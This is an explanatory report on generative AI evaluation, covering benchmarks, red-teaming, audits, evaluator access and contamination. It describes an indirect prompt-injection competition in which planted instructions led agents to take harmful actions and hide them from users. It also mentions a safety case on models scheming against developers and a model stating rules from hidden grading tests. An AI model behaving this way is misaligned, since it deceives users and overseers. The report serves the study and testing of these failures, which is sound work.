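# Types of Generative AI Evaluation: How Benchmarks, Red-Teaming, Impact Assessments and Audits Relate

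## What counts as evaluating a generative AI system

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. Each is built around a model, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called weights, are set by training on data. The developer builds the model into a product that people can use. Evaluating generative AI means systematically studying the model, the product, what happens when people use it, or the company that makes it. An evaluation can be an exam with an answer key, a week in which hired specialists try to make a chatbot misbehave, a document setting out whom a new system might harm, or an outside firm's review of a developer's records. Developers, regulators and researchers do all of these things, and they use the same few words to describe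 them.

### Why there is no specification to test against

A payroll program has a specification, so a tester can use the tax tables to work out what it should print for a given salary, then check the output. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, explain that this approach does not work for generative AI because developers build these systems to be open-ended. The same chatbot drafts contracts, explains homework and keeps lonely people company, and nobody has written down the correct output for each. Without a fixed use to test, evaluators tend to choose vague targets such as "general intelligence".

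The same input can also lead to different answers, because the software picks its words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to some medical question once in a thousand tries. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but if a million people ask, about a thousand will receive dangerous answers. Some harms develop over many exchanges. Weidinger and colleagues point to "relationships" between people and chatbots that may become harmful over time, which a test of one question and one reply could not detect.

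Measuring even a familiar risk like misinformation takes several kinds of study. An evaluator can judge whether a statement is false from the output alone, but testing whether readers believe it requires an experiment with readers, and learning how it spreads requires studying the wider systems the AI feeds into. It therefore helps to identify what an evaluation measured before judging how good it is.

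### Model, system, setting, organisation

An evaluation usually examines one of four things. The *model* is the trained function by itself. The *system* is the model plus everything the developer attaches to it: standing instructions (the system prompt), filters on inputs and outputs, web search, memory, and tools that let it send an email or run a program. The *setting* is the system as used by particular people for particular purposes. The *organisation* is the company that decides what to release and protects the weights.

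A good result at one of these levels may not carry over to the next. Suppose a company asks its model five hundred times, in plain words, to write an email that tricks someone into paying a fake invoice, and the model refuses every time. The company then builds an office assistant on that model, with access to a mailbox, web search and a send button. A user asks the assistant to find out who pays the invoices at another firm, copy the style of one of that firm's suppliers, draft a polite note about new bank details, and send it. Each request looks like office work, so the assistant complies and commits fraud, even though the model passed its test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this general pattern "safe components, unsafe assembly". They also describe the reverse, in which strong controls keep the risk low even though the model has worrying abilities.

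Evaluators can easily measure how much the parts surrounding a model matter. *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025), a study of safety filters for health-related assistants, compares six ways of deploying an assistant on the same hundred prompts, half of them malicious. A deployment with a strict system prompt blocked 11 of the 50 malicious prompts, one with a rule-based input filter blocked 26, and those that used an AI judge to screen the input or the output blocked all 50. Fifty prompts make a small test, but the results vary far too much for a single safety score to describe the underlying model.

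Products differ in less obvious ways too. According to *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a model's output changes with the modality of the exchange and with whether the model can search the web. An accuracy test run through the API, the connection programmers use, can therefore miss how the phone app behaves. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give Claude as an example in *FLARE-AI*, a project on reporting flaws in AI systems. The name covers several model families and versions, modes such as extended thinking, and access routes that include the website, the API and other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms they surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text, which makes it hard for a developer to find the fault.

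Experts can also be unclear about what is being evaluated. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that a model was not capable of scheming, meaning covertly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools, guardrails and scaffolds (the software that lets a model work through a task in steps). The distinction matters because the argument might hold for only one of these.

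Whether an answer is harmful also depends on the setting, including who is using the system. Advice on fasting that is harmless for most adults can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and a test that includes only the question, with no information about the user, cannot detect the difference. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes most safety evaluations as tests of isolated prompts, aimed either at capabilities (what a model can do) or at propensities (how it tends to behave). Weidinger and colleagues cite a count from December 2023, now old, in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for people interacting with the system.

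One reason to include the organisation when evaluating a system is that how a company deploys and secures a model can undermine a good result, even if the model itself doesn't change. Brundage and colleagues list several ways this can happen. An auditor may examine the flagship product but not an internal tool with broader permissions. The developer may relax a filter after the test, so the result describes a configuration no longer in use. Or thieves may copy the weights and run them without the public product's safeguards.

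### Borrowed words

The main terms come from older fields. *Benchmark*, as used here, comes from machine learning, where researchers compared their programs on shared datasets with a fixed score. *Red team* comes from military exercises in which some officers played the enemy. Computer security then adopted the term for hired attackers, who are similar to penetration testers, the people paid to break into a client's network and report how they did it. *Audit* comes from finance, where an outside accountant examines a company's books so that investors who cannot see them can rely on the accounts. *Impact assessment* comes from environmental policy, particularly the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead.

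AI has borrowed terms for evaluation from other fields and uses them loosely. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, found people using auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. Red-teaming, for example, can mean two different activities. Some organisers want to discover harms that nobody foresaw, which requires many kinds of tester, freedom to explore and realistic scenarios. Others want to know whether a particular safeguard holds, which calls for specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. An organisation that runs one kind of exercise and reports it as the other overestimates what it has learned.

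"Audit" has an even wider range of meanings. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* calls its own comparison of model outputs an audit. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for a far more demanding examination of the companies that build the most capable models, and they wrote in January 2026 that it did not yet exist. Both usages are defensible, so either kind of audit could satisfy a law that required only "an audit".

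People just as often use different words for the same activity. Bogen notes that "auditing" usually implies some independence, but it can involve nearly the same techniques as what others call evaluation. The two words now appear together in lawmaking. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits conducted by AI evaluators, and that lawmakers were still learning what the job involves. The reports that developers publish with a new release also go by two names, "model card" and "system card". In principle the names distinguish a model from a system, but Brundage and colleagues observe that each kind of card often covers both.

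Their own paper arranges the terms most neatly. *Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. *Evaluation* covers any measurement or analysis of models, systems and the organisations that run them. *Assessment* is broader than either, since it may involve evaluation, verification or both. An *audit* is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims so that other people can trust a stated fact, or trust that the organisation meets a standard.

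Suppose a developer states how much computing power it used to train a model and says the model refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. Checking the computing figure against the logs is verification. Measuring how the model responds to a new set of weapons questions is evaluation. Rerunning the developer's own test to check the 99% figure is both verification and evaluation. This work becomes an audit if a qualified outsider does it against a stated standard and issues a conclusion that others can rely on. "Frontier AI auditing" adds that the auditor must be a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information, and describes four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels.

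Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the broadest term, which makes an impact assessment sound like the general case when it is a rather specific kind of document. This report therefore uses "evaluation" for everything they call assessment, and keeps their meanings of "verification" and "audit".

### Who evaluates, and what they get to see

A *first party* is the developer evaluating its own work, a *second party* is someone the developer hires or contracts with, and a *third party* is independent of the developer. Much regulation accepts the developer's own evaluation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions, of which 90 allow self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions are counted in both groups because they offer a choice.

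The term "third-party" is sometimes used loosely to include second parties. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, applies it to assessments that the Forum's member firms arrange. Here, an assessor under contract to the developer is a second party.

A recent arrangement does not quite fit either label. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges in their companies. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations taking part. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, keeps editorial control of its report, and will disclose which requests for access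 OpenAI turned down. OpenAI approves the staff, decides what they may see, can ask for redactions of non-public information, and bars publication of results about models it uses only internally.

Transluce looks like a third party based on its funding, but its contract makes it a second party. The contract seems the better guide because it determines what the assessors can find out and whom they can tell. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly describes independent evaluation across the field as relying on the goodwill of a few companies that control the terms.

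*Access* is the usual word for what an evaluator may see and use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. For access to the model they use three terms from software testing:

- With *black-box* access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs.
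- With *grey-box* access, the evaluator also sees some of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words.
- With *white-box* access, the evaluator can inspect the model's inner computations in full and can fine-tune it, which means training it further.

Sources differ on where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with black-box access may sometimes see this text, while *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it under grey-box access in its glossary. Transluce will be reading raw chains of thought from OpenAI's models, so its access could be called either black-box or grey-box.

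The information and time evaluators get can matter as much as their access to a model's internals. An evaluator who does not know which filters were running cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' time with a model before release ranged from none to more than twenty business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose filling this gap with three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

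Those levels mostly leave out access to the company itself, which for Brundage and colleagues includes board minutes, records of computing use and interviews with staff. The embedded assessors have much less of this access than the September promise implied. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects the relationships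 to deepen. These limits may hardly matter to someone testing a model, but they restrict anyone evaluating the organisation, because what the staff say to each other is a good part of the evidence.

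## Benchmarks and what they measure

A benchmark has five parts: a set of tasks, a format for presenting them to the model, a rule for scoring each answer, a way of combining the scores, and something to compare the result with. An evaluator who keeps all five fixed can run the same test on any number of models.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry nonprofit. Its tasks are prompts written to draw out bad behaviour in twelve hazard categories, from violent crime to health advice, such as a request for instructions on making a bomb. The tester sends each prompt as a single message and records one reply. A group of language models trained for the job then compares the reply with a written standard and marks it as violating or not. People also rate a small share of the replies to check the models' marks. The benchmark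 converts the marks into grades from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard, so buyers can compare chatbots. MLCommons provides practice prompts but keeps a second set hidden. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the grades do not cover harms that take a longer conversation to develop.

Benchmarks allow more repeatable comparisons than any other kind of evaluation. Two red teams will try different attacks, so a difference in what they find may come from the teams. If two models are tested on the same benchmark, a difference in their scores comes from the models, apart from chance. This holds only if the test format is also the same. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and checked some of their results against HELM, an earlier benchmarking project at Stanford. On ten shared benchmarks, the two rankings of models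 agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means an identical order. On four others, the average was only 0.25, probably because HELM had shown the models a few solved examples first. Only three models appeared in both projects, so these figures are rough.

### From a concept to a score

A test can be repeated exactly and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things like personality that nobody can observe directly.

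*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem, and borrows a four-level scheme from political science. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, including the observable signs an evaluator will look for. The *instrument* is whatever records those signs, such as a set of prompts with guidelines for raters. The *measurements* are the resulting scores. *Position* criticizes machine learning researchers for tending to jump from the background concept straight to an instrument, which makes it hard to know what they have measured.

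The background concept "harmful medical advice" can cover advice that recommends the wrong drug, leaves out an urgent test, causes needless fear, adds to the patient's costs or ignores what the patient wants. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes seven dimensions of harm for medical answers, including psychological harm, economic harm and harm to autonomy. Such a list can miss harms when too few kinds of people help write it. Wallach and colleagues, whose example is text that demeans social groups, note that a researcher's list of demeaning patterns might omit calling people with disabilities "inspirational", which members of the group could point out.

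*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) uses a narrower, clinical definition for its benchmark, NOHARM. Specialists rate each action a doctor might take in a case by how far its benefit outweighs its harm, using World Health Organization severity levels. An assistant errs if it recommends an inappropriate action or omits an appropriate one. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, so a definition that covered only bad recommendations would have missed most of them.

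Two benchmarks can both fairly be called tests of medical safety and still produce opposite rankings because they define safety differently. On their benchmark, Wu and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical assistant that never recommends anything would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, whereas the real systems ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. On AILuminate, which counts health advice among its hazards, a chatbot that refused every question would presumably do very well.

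The NOHARM instrument starts from 100 real questions that doctors sent to specialists at an academic medical centre. Physicians altered details to make 1,000 variants. The answer key lists 4,249 possible actions with three expert ratings each. For clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, the experts' ratings fell within two points of one another 95.5% of the time. Because the questions came from doctors, a good result may not carry over to a worried parent who types two vague sentences. Results also depend on how the request is worded. When the researchers added a prompt that encouraged complete answers, general-purpose models improved and specialised clinical tools got worse.

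In the last step, Wu and colleagues compute a score that combines precision (P), the share of recommended actions that are right, with recall (R), the share of right actions that the assistant recommended. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), with extra weight for severe errors. Without the weights, an assistant with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72, and so does one with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. The first gives little bad advice but leaves a lot out, while the second mentions nearly everything necessary but also a good deal that it shouldn't. Wu and colleagues also publish precision and recall separately, which helps a hospital see which kind of assistant it would be buying.

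### How well benchmarks hold up

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark developers do this work. The team began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model cut those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers then recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

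Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Bean and colleagues show how the choice of tasks can unintentionally mislead. Questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a high score on them does not predict how well a model will do with harder numbers.

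These percentages describe what papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has defended its validity in writing. The reviewers also disagreed in some cases. On 46 papers that two people read, their agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 16.0% figure is probably the most reliable, because checking whether a paper contains a statistical test requires little judgement.

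Desai and colleagues used benchmark scores to check validity, reasoning that two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often agreed only weakly. In one comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

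The accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, can reflect a model's reasoning ability as well as its bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy rankings follow reasoning benchmarks more closely than they follow other bias benchmarks. This is troubling because developers often report no other measure of bias when they release a model.

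However, weak agreement alone does not make a benchmark invalid. Desai and colleagues compare safety concepts to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. "Bias" may also combine several such properties. If so, a developer who reports one bias benchmark has covered only one of them.

### Contamination and saturation

Models learn from enormous collections of text, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers. This is called contamination, and it lets a model score well from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test for contamination on four base models, which have had only their initial training on text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the benchmark's next questions in order, with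 their solutions, including the typo "examble" in one of them. Over many runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. The lower average probably understates what ERNIE can do, since a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised, but its original first place isn't reliable either.

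A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark's style without training on the questions, a practice known as benchmaxxing. On 89 coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8% of attempts at the original versions and 68.0% of attempts at versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. Some of that drop could be because the new versions are harder. It is harder to explain away that, on nine of 63 other tasks, the same model stated rules that appear only in the hidden grading tests. Its predecessor did so on one.

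Keeping some questions private is the usual defence against memorisation, and it also makes memorisation detectable. Wu and colleagues deliberately had two models memorise the public part of NOHARM. Both then scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the actual evaluation showed that pattern.

Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close together, near the highest level reached so far, that evaluators can no longer tell them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical error in that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they call high.

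The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%. Calculated with 100 questions, the error is about 3.4 points and the index is 0.70, just inside the "high" band. With all 10,000, the error would be about 0.3 points and the index practically zero. When they used the full question counts, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, but the ranking by saturation barely changed. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

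They also found that older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. The age trend was not statistically significant, and the link with size is partly automatic because the saturation formula includes the number of questions. Keeping the test private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If a benchmark is valid, saturation may also mean that models have mastered the task.

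### The ceiling and the floor

A near-perfect score can still hide failures, depending on how evaluators count. Google researchers published the benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026. It has 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that follow the same logic. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times.

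The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure is how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

| Model | One try | Four out of four on one question | Sixteen out of sixteen in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
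| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

Some of this fall is arithmetic. If a model gets a question right on five of its six tries, only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries contain no mistake, so one mistake cuts the score for the whole family to a third. The table also shows that GPT-6.2 Astra's score barely falls when it has to answer the same question repeatedly. Most of its failures are on questions that it gets wrong every time, even though it can solve close variants of them. An evaluator with only one version of each question would find or miss such a failure by luck.

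Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks show a model's best performance but hide its worst. Their evidence supports this, with two cautions. They kept a question only if at least one model had failed it during development, so 85.8% is not a success rate for everyday requests. The figure also has no human equivalent. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores, but nobody tested whether people could get sixteen out of sixteen.

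The best-case score matters more to someone brainstorming slogans, who can throw away bad answers, while someone relying on a model to read doses from photographed labels needs a good worst-case score. Errors of visual perception made up about 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. On NOHARM, a medical benchmark, every model did worse when physicians changed details that should have made no difference. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the leading models doubled their average scores within a year on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, but that their worst-case performance was still a third lower. A model that answers correctly sixteen times out of sixteen may still fail once in a thousand tries.

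### The case for benchmarks

Weidinger and colleagues think static benchmarks are a poor way to show how safe a product is in real use, but they credit benchmarks with giving researchers shared directions. Most of the criticism above was also possible because benchmarks have fixed questions and recorded answers. Researchers could remove ERNIE's leaked questions and recalculate the ranking, or compare BBQ with dozens of other tests. The findings of a red team or an auditor are much harder to rework in this way.

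Benchmarks also let researchers reuse expert judgement. NOHARM took 29 physicians and 12,747 ratings to build, but the researchers could then use the same ratings to evaluate 45 language models and four clinical tools. Running a large collection of benchmarks still takes money and computing time. According to figures cited by Weidinger and colleagues, testing 30 models with HELM in 2022 cost $38,000 for access to the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones.

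Researchers can repair benchmarks, too. A model could do well on early refusal tests by refusing almost everything, so researchers wrote over-refusal tests made of harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tend to have lower over-refusal scores, as one would expect if the new tests capture the excess caution that the old ones missed. Weidinger and colleagues suggest basing such corrections on experience after release. For example, if developers saw that users often misapplied working code, they could add a test of whether the code is easy to understand, though someone would first have to notice the problem outside the benchmark.

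## Red-teaming as a search for failures

Red-teaming is one way to find problems that benchmarks don't yet cover. A red team tries to make an AI system fail or help someone do harm. Its members make an attempt, read the reply, and use what they learn to choose the next one.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of attack prompts for large language models (LLMs). Twenty of them described red-teaming as exploration. A prompt can be any combination of words, so nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them, and the hard part is deciding where to look. The other two described red-teaming as a sorting task, with harm defined beforehand. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students, so people who do this work inside companies may see it differently.

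The failures that red-teaming finds depend on who the testers are, what the organisers ask them to look for and when they stop. The right choices depend on whether the organisers want to discover unforeseen harms or test a known safeguard.

### Discovering harms and testing safeguards

Suppose a company is about to release a homework assistant for teenagers and wants to find problems it hasn't thought of. It needs teachers, parents, teenagers and speakers of several languages, and it should tell them little more than to use the assistant and report whatever worries them. The company also wants to know whether the assistant's training not to give advice on self-harm still works when users try to get around it. For this it needs people who are good at bypassing safeguards, a written rule for which replies count as a breach, and a limit on effort that matches what a determined teenager might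 put in.

Each group would do the other's job badly. The specialists might break the self-harm safeguard but never notice that the assistant belittles weaker pupils. The parents might notice the belittling within an hour, but their failure to break the safeguard would make it look stronger than it is.

Finding failures requires testers who act like ordinary users as well as attackers. Microsoft's red team does both, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025). In one operation, its members talked to a chatbot as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. In another, they asked an image generator for everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender, and recorded the genders shown in 50 images per prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when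 it reaches someone who did nothing to provoke it, yet most safety research assumes a hostile user.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of safeguards, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants attacked AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email, by planting instructions in something the agent would read, such as a message or a web page. Each of the 41 scenarios specified the exact harmful action to bring about, and in most of them an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid the action from its user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

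Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack, which a real attacker usually couldn't. This makes sense for testing a safeguard, because a safeguard that withstands a well-informed attacker should also withstand one who knows less. But the success rates therefore do not estimate how often such attacks work in practice.

#### Instructions

Small changes to a red team's instructions can alter what it finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, examples and how precisely they named the harm; one set simply told people to "make the AI behave badly".

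The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models. For harms to people's autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% with the broadest wording to 15.3% with the narrowest. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7%. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (about 1.31).

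Those two factors are rough, since they come from only three kinds of harm and five models, and human testers may respond to wording differently from an AI attacker. A broad instruction may also do better because it lets the attacker drift towards easy targets. Still, the experiment supports the researchers' main conclusion that when an exercise finds few harms in some area, the result reflects its instructions as well as the model.

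#### When to stop

A team looking for unforeseen harms can reasonably stop when new sessions only turn up kinds of failure already on its list. A team testing whether anyone can break a safeguard can stop after one breach, but a team measuring how hard it is to break has to set the amount of effort in advance and keep going after a breach. In practice, the exercises that Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed had time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone asks whether a user could do anything with it.

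The Gray Swan competition shows why the rule for when to stop red-teaming has to match the aim. For every model, successful attacks kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts, so the total gave no natural stopping point. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so many of the later successes may be reworded versions of earlier attacks. An organiser who wants to discover new failures would need to count kinds of failure, and that count could have levelled off much earlier.

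### The early public exercises

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), is the best record of how companies first used red-teaming on generative AI. They searched public reports and news stories and found six exercises to study. Five of these each tested one company's model or product: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two generations of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was a public event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where visitors attacked models from several companies.

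Some organisers handpicked experts, some recruited crowdworkers or conference visitors, and some had language models generate the attacks. Most organisers set broad goals, hoping that testers would cover many risks. But crowdworkers and visitors typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and with so little time, some kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. Harms that were harder to produce may have gone untested. Experts had fewer limits, and in two of the exercises, red-teaming reportedly lasted six or seven months before release.

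All six exercises uncovered harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None ended in a decision not to release the model. The organisers published examples of what they had found in only three cases, and only one exercise released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could rarely tell whether a problem had gone away.

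Six cases found through public reports cannot represent the industry. A company that shelved a model after red-teaming would have little reason to publicise it, so finding no such decision among the six is weaker evidence than it seems. The missing details about fixes are harder to excuse, because these companies had chosen to talk about their red-teaming.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk and the method of attack. They called a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about what counts as harmful, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if people agree, as with leaks of private data. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt with dissentive risks, 19 with consentive ones, 14 with both and 2 with neither. The boundary is debatable, since the researchers list bomb-making questions as a dissentive risk.

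In the survey, 20 papers relied on manual testing, and 42 combined manual work with AI, for instance to write test prompts. Another 14 used a procedure that repeatedly alters a prompt until it causes a failure, and 28 attacked a specific weak point, such as the training data or poor support for some languages. The survey included work that researchers had called red-teaming or that used very similar techniques.

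### How practice has changed

The most detailed company account since then comes from Microsoft, whose red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from them. The team first identifies the damage a product could do where people will use it, then works backwards to how an attacker might cause it. This approach favours testing whole systems. In one operation, the team extracted private user data by combining several modest weaknesses in an application, which a test of the model alone would have missed. Simple attacks also often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and real attackers prefer them because they need fewer resources.

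Red-teaming has also become more automated. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT generates variations of a prompt, runs attacks and scores the replies, so the team can repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely it is to work. Bullwinkel and colleagues still rely on people to choose the risks and to judge replies in fields like medicine. In research, automated methods have become far more common than manual exercises. Feffer, Qian and colleagues found 190 works on automated methods and 38 instances of manual exercises.

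Microsoft also describes "break-fix cycles", in which one team attacks, another repairs, and the attackers return. These cycles partly address the complaint about missing follow-up. However, the account is Microsoft's own, built around five selected cases, and it contains more evidence of how the team works than of how often its findings changed a product.

Organisers have also opened red-teaming to many more outsiders. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public exercises held in late 2024. For a pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), any adult living in the United States could sign up, and 457 people did. They tried to make an AI meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. Thirty of the highest scorers then attacked office software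 at a security conference and assessed whether NIST's list of AI risks helped them. In the third exercise, run with Singapore's government, people from nine countries looked for bias in their own languages and cultures.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own staff may be too alike and may look for harms as the company defines them. A public team adds other backgrounds and knowledge of local norms. The NIST pilot only partly tested this idea, because the organisers recruited widely but chose the three scenarios themselves and asked for as many violations as possible. The Singapore exercise fits the argument better, since an English-speaking team can miss a bias that is obvious to a speaker of another language.

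Prize contests have also grown. Dziemian and colleagues' competition offered $40,000 in total. In October 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the new version offers $300,000. Microsoft has started an External Red Team Alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts, which Siva Kumar (2026) announced in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*.

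In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI red-teaming is still too narrow. Military and security red teams also question plans before anyone carries them out, whereas AI companies mostly attack a finished model. A red team with the older, wider remit could have asked whether the homework assistant should exist at all. Microsoft's focus on whole systems addresses part of this criticism, but its team still tests products that someone has already decided to build.

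### Penetration tests, bug bounties and fixed lists of attacks

Penetration testers look for ways into a computer system. A red team imitates a particular kind of adversary and may use any route that adversary would, including tricking the staff. Their work overlaps on AI products. Microsoft's red team found that a video-processing application used an outdated component with a well-known kind of security flaw. A penetration tester could have found this flaw without knowing that the product contained any AI. Testing how a chatbot talks to a grieving user, however, falls outside penetration testing.

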